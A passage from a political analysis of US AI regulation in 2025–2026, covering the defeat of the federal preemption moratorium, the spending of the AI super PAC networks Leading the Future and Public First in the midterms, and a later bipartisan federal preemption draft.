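Few Republicans had been asked to vote on frontier safety alone, so their views on it are hard to infer. A Republican who ignored Hawley's bill may have had no strong opinion about catastrophic risk, or may have disliked creating a new federal program. Greene's remark about not knowing what AI could do in ten years came close to the safety advocates' view. But she concluded that states should keep their powers, which does not mean she wanted them to test AI models.

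### Blocking a ban and passing a rule

The coalition against the moratorium was broader than the one for SB 1047, whose only prominent supporter from the right was Musk. In 2025, elected Republicans led part of the opposition, and they were better allies than Musk because they had voters and powers of their own that they could use to change the result.

Opposing the moratorium was also easier than agreeing on a safety law. Sanders and Newsom could oppose it together without agreeing on what their states should do about AI. A conservative who wanted to protect children from chatbots and a union that wanted to limit automated management could both keep their own plans. To support a safety law, they would have to agree on which companies to cover, what those companies must do and what happens if they fail. SB 1047's supporters agreed on one text partly because Wiener wrote it before most of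 them joined.

Procedure also helped the opponents of preemption. Four Republican senators could remove the moratorium, whereas a new federal safety law would normally need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, and then the president's signature. They could also threaten to delay a budget or defense bill that party leaders badly wanted, an advantage that nobody promoting a safety law had.

One weakness of blocking preemption is that its supporters need to win only once. Opponents stopped it in July and again in December, but Trump found another way to pursue it. Opponents also had to keep together groups that might each accept a different compromise, as Blackburn briefly did.

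California and New York both passed frontier safety laws in 2025, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but Democrats had enough votes in each state to pass them alone. Conservatives did more to keep Congress from overriding these laws than to pass them. A few Republican legislators in both states voted for the new duties, and Hawley wanted to go further, but the cross-party coalition of 2025 mainly agreed on who should be allowed to regulate AI.

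## 2026: campaign money and the midterm elections

In August 2025, a month after the Senate removed the moratorium, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future to change who sat in Congress. It is a network of super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. A few months later, AI safety advocates started a rival network, Public First, whose largest donor was Anthropic. Together the networks spent more than $100 million on the November 2026 midterms.

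### Why both networks supported both parties

Leading the Future took its plan from Fairshake, a crypto industry super PAC. Fairshake spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 punishing candidates who wanted rules the industry disliked and helping friendly candidates in either party, with ads that hardly mentioned crypto (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026). Leading the Future's ads would likewise discuss subjects such as immigration and economic opportunity, even if that meant leaving out AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

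Leading the Future wanted a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. Republicans could not pass such a law alone, since it would normally need 60 votes in the Senate and some Republicans had helped defeat the moratorium. The network therefore had one arm for Democrats, Think Big, and another for Republicans, American Mission. HR NEWS (2026) explained in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* that the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, could run issue ads without disclosing its donors. In Texas, however, the network had spent only on Republicans by mid-March, The Texas Tribune (2026) found.

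Public First had the same problem with the Senate, and it also wanted Republicans who would vote against overriding state laws. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, led the group, which also had an arm for each party. In July 2026 its nonprofit, Public First Action, announced $15 million for a dozen Republican members of Congress it considered supportive of "AI security and accountability" (Arizona Capitol Times, 2026).

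By September, Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News. Sledge reported that Anthropic gave on the condition that the nonprofit not spend the money on elections. The condition probably mattered little to the network as a whole, because the nonprofit could pay for its other work with Anthropic's money and use other donors' money for campaigns. Dario Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money.

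OpenAI's connection to Leading the Future was less clear. The company said that it neither funded nor directed the network, and that Brockman and his wife had given their $25 million as private citizens. But Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, had advised the founders, and the director of Build American AI named OpenAI in a text message as one of his four funders, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. The network denied ever receiving money from OpenAI.

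Support from either network is weak evidence of a candidate's beliefs. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent about $290,000 on ads for Val Hoyle, an Oregon congresswoman who had called preemption "government overreach". When Transformer asked her about the endorsement for *An Oregon congresswoman distanced herself from Leading the Future*, Hoyle first stressed that AI must not harm workers, then revised her statement several times, eventually welcoming the network's interest in a broader coalition.

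Both networks ran ads for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the Florida governor's race. Public First's ads praised his apparent opposition to federal preemption. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on him, but he ended up supporting state AI rules that its donors opposed.

### What the networks spent

The totals below come from a Bloomberg article that NDTV Profit carried after the election, when two of the races where Leading the Future had backed a candidate were still undecided.

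| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress supported | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates who won | 41 | 10 |

Other totals differ, mainly because the networks announced more money than they reported to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million in 2025, but Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) found $50.8 million in its filings. The larger figure probably included pledges and money held by the nonprofit. By June the network claimed more than $140 million, while WYSU (2026) reported that it had raised more than $75 million. Public First's $80 million figure also came from the group itself.

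The spending totals have a similar gap. Sledge's analysis of FEC records put the two networks' spending on the primaries at $50.7 million. Leading the Future spent $27.4 million on the primaries, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, leaving roughly $23 million for Public First. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reported that by October 26 Leading the Future had spent another $7.4 million on general election races and still had $34 million.

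Those two sums come to about $35 million, well short of the $54 million in the table. The network may have spent heavily in the last week, or Bloomberg may have counted state races such as Donalds's. Public First reported the $63 million itself, and that figure probably included grants to other organizations.

Outsiders had trouble following the money. Public First Action gave one of those grants, worth $2 million, to Latino Victory Fund, a super PAC that then spent $2 million helping Manny Rutinel win a Democratic primary in Colorado. Neither group told voters about the arrangement before they voted, according to Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC*. This was legal, but it fits poorly with a campaign for transparency. Leading the Future put more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group alleged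 that this broke the disclosure rules.

Leading the Future mostly chose candidates who were likely to win anyway, many of whom had little record on AI, so its higher success rate does not show that its money was more effective. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races. Leading the Future's riskier choices mostly lost. American Mission and an allied committee spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost a seat her party had considered safe. Public First also supported several Republicans who lost.

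Spending on candidates in safe seats can still make sense, because a member of Congress who did not need a group's help to win may take its calls anyway. Leading the Future could also benefit from a few allies in influential positions, since it is easier to stop a federal law than to pass one.

### Alex Bores

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman behind the RAISE Act. He had a computer science degree and had worked in the technology industry for almost a decade. In 2026 he ran for Congress in New York's 12th District, where Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring. The district covers much of Manhattan and is so heavily Democratic that whoever won the June Democratic primary would in practice win the seat.

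Leading the Future made Bores its first major target in November 2025 and soon promised to spend at least $10 million against him. In *Alex Bores*, an essay for The Nation, Bores wrote that the network's founders wanted to "make an example" of him. He predicted that his defeat would lead politicians everywhere to avoid the subject of AI, while his victory would show them that a candidate could win despite the industry's money.

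The ads against Bores attacked his past job at Palantir, a software company whose technology the government uses for deportations, rather than the RAISE Act. Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder, was among the network's donors. Common Dreams' *‘What Oligarchy Looks Like’* reported that current and former Palantir employees called an ad deceptive because the company had been much less involved in deportations when Bores worked there. The choice of subject suggests that the network did not expect Manhattan Democrats to hold AI regulation against him.

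More AI money supported Bores than opposed him. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, counted $19 million for him from several groups and $8 million against. Bloomberg reported $15 million from Public First alone, and Sledge put the two networks' combined spending at $21.3 million. All three estimates are consistent with about $8 million from Leading the Future, and differ mainly in which groups are counted on Bores's side.

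Bores lost to Micah Lasher, a fellow Assembly member, on June 23 by 34 percent to 39.1 percent, according to Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is “the Fight of Our Time”*. Lasher had worked for Nadler and Governor Hochul, and both endorsed him. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, supported him with $10 million. This support made Lasher the favorite even without the attacks on Bores.

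Leading the Future spent $8 million in the race, but the winner, Lasher, also supported the RAISE Act, so voters did not reject AI regulation by choosing him. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) noted that he had cosponsored the act and wanted a moratorium on building data centers. In his victory speech he told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

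Leading the Future's attacks may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who had helped draft SB 1047 and now worked for Encode, said Bores had been polling in single digits before the network attacked him. Calvin was not neutral, and a candidate in a crowded race often starts low because few voters know his name. The $19 million spent on Bores's behalf would also have made him better known. But much of that money came because Leading the Future had made the race a test of strength, so Calvin's explanation is at least partly right.

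Adam Kovacevich, whose Chamber of Progress had opposed SB 1047, thought both networks were also sending a message to other politicians. Leading the Future wanted them to expect trouble if they regulated AI without the industry's agreement, while Public First wanted them to expect help. Bores lost the primary but came close, so each network could claim partial success.

The broad retreat that Bores feared did not happen. On the day Bores lost, Doug Fiefia, a Republican, won a race for the Utah Senate after defying White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill. Fiefia campaigned against AI super PACs and promised to keep working on the issue. Rutinel, who had sponsored AI legislation in Colorado, won his primary that summer and his seat in November.

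### Scott Wiener

Wiener ran for the San Francisco seat that Nancy Pelosi had held for almost 40 years. California's top two primary finishers advance to the general election regardless of party, so his opponent in November was another Democrat, San Francisco supervisor Connie Chan. Pelosi had endorsed Chan in May. The Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* reported that Chan conceded the day after the election, while officials were still counting ballots.

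The candidates' supporters divided differently from the two sides of SB 1047. The California Federation of Labor Unions had backed both that bill and SB 53, yet it endorsed Chan, as did the state's largest teachers' union. Wiener had the support of the state and local Democratic parties, Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas and AFSCME, a union of public employees. He also had money from some wealthy technology leaders, whose backing he had sought while he was writing AI laws. Labor's help on those laws evidently did not commit unions to endorsing Wiener, whom they also judged on the rest of his record in Sacramento.

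AI influenced the race most clearly through money. In October, Public First Action gave another $3 million to an outside committee supporting Wiener, possibly more than Chan's own campaign had in total, according to *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift* (Zhou, 2026). That was a large sum for one city in the last weeks of a campaign, but Wiener already had more prominent party endorsements and a long record in office, so the donation may not have decided the race.

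AI was a small part of the public argument. Wiener had more than 100 laws to his name and was best known for his work on housing and gay and transgender rights. His supporters told the Los Angeles Times that he was an effective legislator. He mentioned AI once in his victory statement, in a list that began with housing and health care, saying that people and not "massive corporations" should decide how the country used the technology.

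Pelosi tied her endorsement to her long effort to elect women, and she did not present it as a judgment on AI either. Many observers saw it as a rebuke to Wiener for entering the race before she announced her retirement, according to CBS News' *Wiener claims victory in race for Pelosi's congressional seat after Chan concedes*. This does little to support the theory that Pelosi opposed SB 1047 to weaken a rival to her daughter, because by 2026 she had a newer grievance against Wiener and the candidate she endorsed was not a relative.

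### What became of the other allies of 2024

The investors' alliance lost its best-known Democrat, Ron Conway. He had lobbied against SB 1047, and he was an early donor to Leading the Future and the only prominent Democrat it named. Moore (2025), in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook*, noted that Conway had been angry with the crypto super PAC the year before. In mid-October 2026 he distanced himself from Leading the Future as well and said through a spokesperson that he would not give again. He started a separate effort to repair relations between Silicon Valley and the Democratic Party.

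Brockman had already abandoned a second gift of $25 million because OpenAI employees objected so strongly to the network after the Bores race. He wrote to colleagues that it had become "so much of a distraction", according to a New York Times report quoted in Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*. When employees of AI companies publicly opposed their employers over SB 1047, the companies did not change their positions, but the objections at OpenAI seem to have cost the industry's campaign a good deal of money.

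Leading the Future could not solve its problem with Democrats by supporting more of them. Around the end of September, the New York Times counted that the four main AI super PACs had spent $28 million for 21 Democrats and nearly $19 million for 30 Republicans. But the network's donors gave mostly to Republicans. According to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), Andreessen and Horowitz spent $116 million on the elections and the Brockmans spent $50 million, mainly for Republicans.

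Progressive groups used this to make the network's support embarrassing. In April the Tech Oversight Project (2026) published a letter asking Democrats in Congress, including Josh Gottheimer and Jimmy Gomez, to disavow the network's endorsement. More than 50 organizations joined a campaign for a pledge to refuse the network's help, according to Bleeding the Future's *Stop AI From Buying Our Elections*. One of them was Indivisible, whose California network had supported SB 1047.

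In June, two Democratic operatives founded Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC whose backers included union members, technology workers and AI safety researchers. It campaigned for both AI safety rules and workers' rights, much like the "popular front" Rob Wiblin had proposed after the 2024 veto. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that the group had nearly $400,000 in mid-July, compared with roughly $31 million for Leading the Future. Guardrails Alliance still spent over $1 million against Gomez, who lost to Angela Gonzalez-Torres in November.

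Elon Musk spent over $445 million, far more than either AI network. About $224 million of that supported Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races. In September, according to the news agency ANI, he posted "Dario is right" in support of Dario Amodei's call to slow the pace of AI development. As in 2024, he agreed with AI safety advocates about the technology while financing a party whose leader rejected restraints on it. His donations reveal little about his views on AI, since he had many other interests in the election, but they show that those views did not determine whom he helped.

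Zoe Lofgren joined a five-member AI commission convened by Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader. Its other members included Gottheimer, whom Leading the Future had endorsed, and Valerie Foushee, who had won a close primary with over $1.6 million from Public First. The Lever, an investigative news site, reported that the commission was full of Democrats who had received unusually large sums from AI-linked donors. The money came from both sides of the dispute. Lofgren's party would control the House from January 2027 and could bring up the federal rules she had preferred to SB 1047.

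In September 2026 Newsom moved somewhat closer to the bill he had vetoed by signing two laws that created a system for designating and registering independent AI auditors. Wiener had dropped audits from SB 53 a year earlier.

### How far the parties sorted

Before 2026, ordinary Republicans and Democrats hardly differed in how much they worried about AI. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, about half of each party was more concerned than excited about AI's growing use, and about a tenth was more excited than concerned, according to Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms now has $200 million*.

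In a May 2026 Fox News poll, Democrats and independents were more likely, by double digits, to say that AI hurt than that it helped in every area the pollsters asked about, while a majority of Republicans supported AI. Most Republicans did not think AI helped privacy, however, since only 13 percent of all voters did, too few to include a majority of Republicans. This poll and the earlier survey asked different questions, so they can't be used to measure how much opinion changed in a year.

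In NBC's Election Day exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Democrats did very well that year, but a majority that large must still include many Republicans. Voters were therefore only partly divided by party on whether AI is risky.

How much this affected their votes is less certain. *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, from the Daily Caller News Foundation, reports that 56 percent in the same exit poll called AI and data centers "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. But Rogelberg cited research by the firm Blue Rose, published before the summer, in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, although it had gained more in importance than any other. People often call an issue important when a pollster names it, so ranking it against others, such as prices or health care, is a harder test.

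Politicians divided more clearly than voters did. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, and dozens of them had run against the technology industry. Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, asked every Democrat to refuse money from AI billionaires. Senator Ed Markey, an opponent of the 2025 moratorium, looked forward to subpoenaing technology executives.

Trump meanwhile tied his party more closely to the companies. In May he postponed an executive order on federal oversight of AI after industry leaders apparently objected. In late September he met executives who, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen, had together given more than $220 million to his super PAC and other Trump projects. Afterward he said the industry needed no government guardrails and could police itself because its leaders "love our country". The Associated Press reported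 that the companies had signed an accord with him that provided for internal controls and outside auditors. The accord was voluntary, like the promises developers made to President Biden in 2023, but Trump offered it as a substitute for regulation.

Some Republicans still wanted the states to act. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida said that Trump's December 2025 order could not block state laws, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, also criticized the order (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). DeSantis could not get his "AI bill of rights" through a Republican legislature in 2026. In Congress, Celeste Maloy of Utah, whom Public First supported, introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks.

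Crediting the Democrats' victory to AI would be a mistake. They won in so many places that any theme they campaigned on can look successful, and most of the people who told Miller and colleagues that AI had made the difference worked for Democrats or for groups that wanted regulation. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist for technology clients, is a more credible source because she had no reason to flatter Democrats. She agreed that AI and data centers had turned voters away, and thought her party's talk of beating China had failed. But she was describing one factor in the result and could not say how large it was.

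### Data centers and frontier safety

Much of the anger that Democrats drew on was about data centers, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI models. Residents objected to the centers' electricity and water use, higher utility bills and the loss of local control. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centers in 2026. Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Sherrod Brown in Ohio both made them an issue in their successful campaigns against Republican incumbents.

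A law like SB 53 would satisfy none of these objections. A company that publishes a plan for preventing biological attacks could still raise its neighbors' electricity bills. Local restrictions on data center construction would do little to make a model safe, since a developer can train it in another town. Only a nationwide moratorium on new data centers, like the one Senator Bernie Sanders proposed, might slow the development of the most advanced models, but it would not require anyone to test them.

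The data center issue did not always divide candidates by their attitude to the industry either. In a Republican primary in Utah, Karianne Lisonbee attacked Representative Blake Moore over a huge project planned for the state. Moore, who won the primary, did not oppose the project. He talked about national security and asked that local communities have a say over water.

The exit poll asked about "AI and data centers" together, so its 56 percent doesn't measure how many voters cared about catastrophic risk. The winning candidates who talked about regulation also meant different things by it. Annie Andrews, who beat Graham in South Carolina, wanted to protect children online and keep phones out of schools. Rutinel worked in Colorado on a law about discrimination by automated systems, which was closer to the bill TechEquity preferred in 2024 than to SB 1047.

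A few politicians did bring up catastrophe. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia accused technology billionaires of building bunkers while they warned that their own AI might cause human extinction. He used the warning mainly to attack their wealth and hypocrisy, as some Hollywood supporters of SB 1047 had. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen similarly told Sledge that people despised the data center construction and resented AI systems that might "automate jobs and maybe kill us all".

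Voters who feel this way may well tolerate a frontier safety law, and few would punish a politician for supporting one. That helps safety advocates, because Leading the Future's threat depended on making such a vote politically damaging. But a legislator could also respond to the same voters by lowering electricity prices or banning chatbots for children, without regulating frontier models.

### A new preemption bill

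Congress had meanwhile returned to the question of who should regulate frontier models. On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had opposed SB 1047, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Leading the Future supported Obernolte in his primary that month.

The draft was stricter on developers than his earlier position suggested. Like SB 53, it would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Licensed independent auditors would examine each company every six months, with full access to its records, staff and systems. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, would oversee this with $300 million over three years, according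 to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

In return, states would lose, for three years, the power to regulate how companies build AI models, though they could still regulate how people use them. That would have overridden most of what California and New York had just enacted. Still, it was a better offer than the 2025 moratorium, and it would have given safety advocates more on audits than SB 53 did.

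The draft failed to win over most of the groups that had defeated the moratorium. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that labor unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats rejected it, the Democrats within hours. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group objected that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". The federal duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

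After the election, Trahan had less need to compromise. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a Politico report that by late November she was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a later bill she had introduced with Obernolte, and might go ahead without him. The new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one, expand safety incident reporting, and require disclosures and audits when companies use AI systems to help build new models with little human involvement.

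Such a federal minimum would leave California and New York free to go further, nearly the opposite of what Leading the Future had spent its money on. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. More than two dozen House members from both parties had just formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, as one of its three chairs. Trahan's bill would need Republicans like him, because Democrats would be four votes short of the 60 they needed in the Senate and Trump could still veto the bill.
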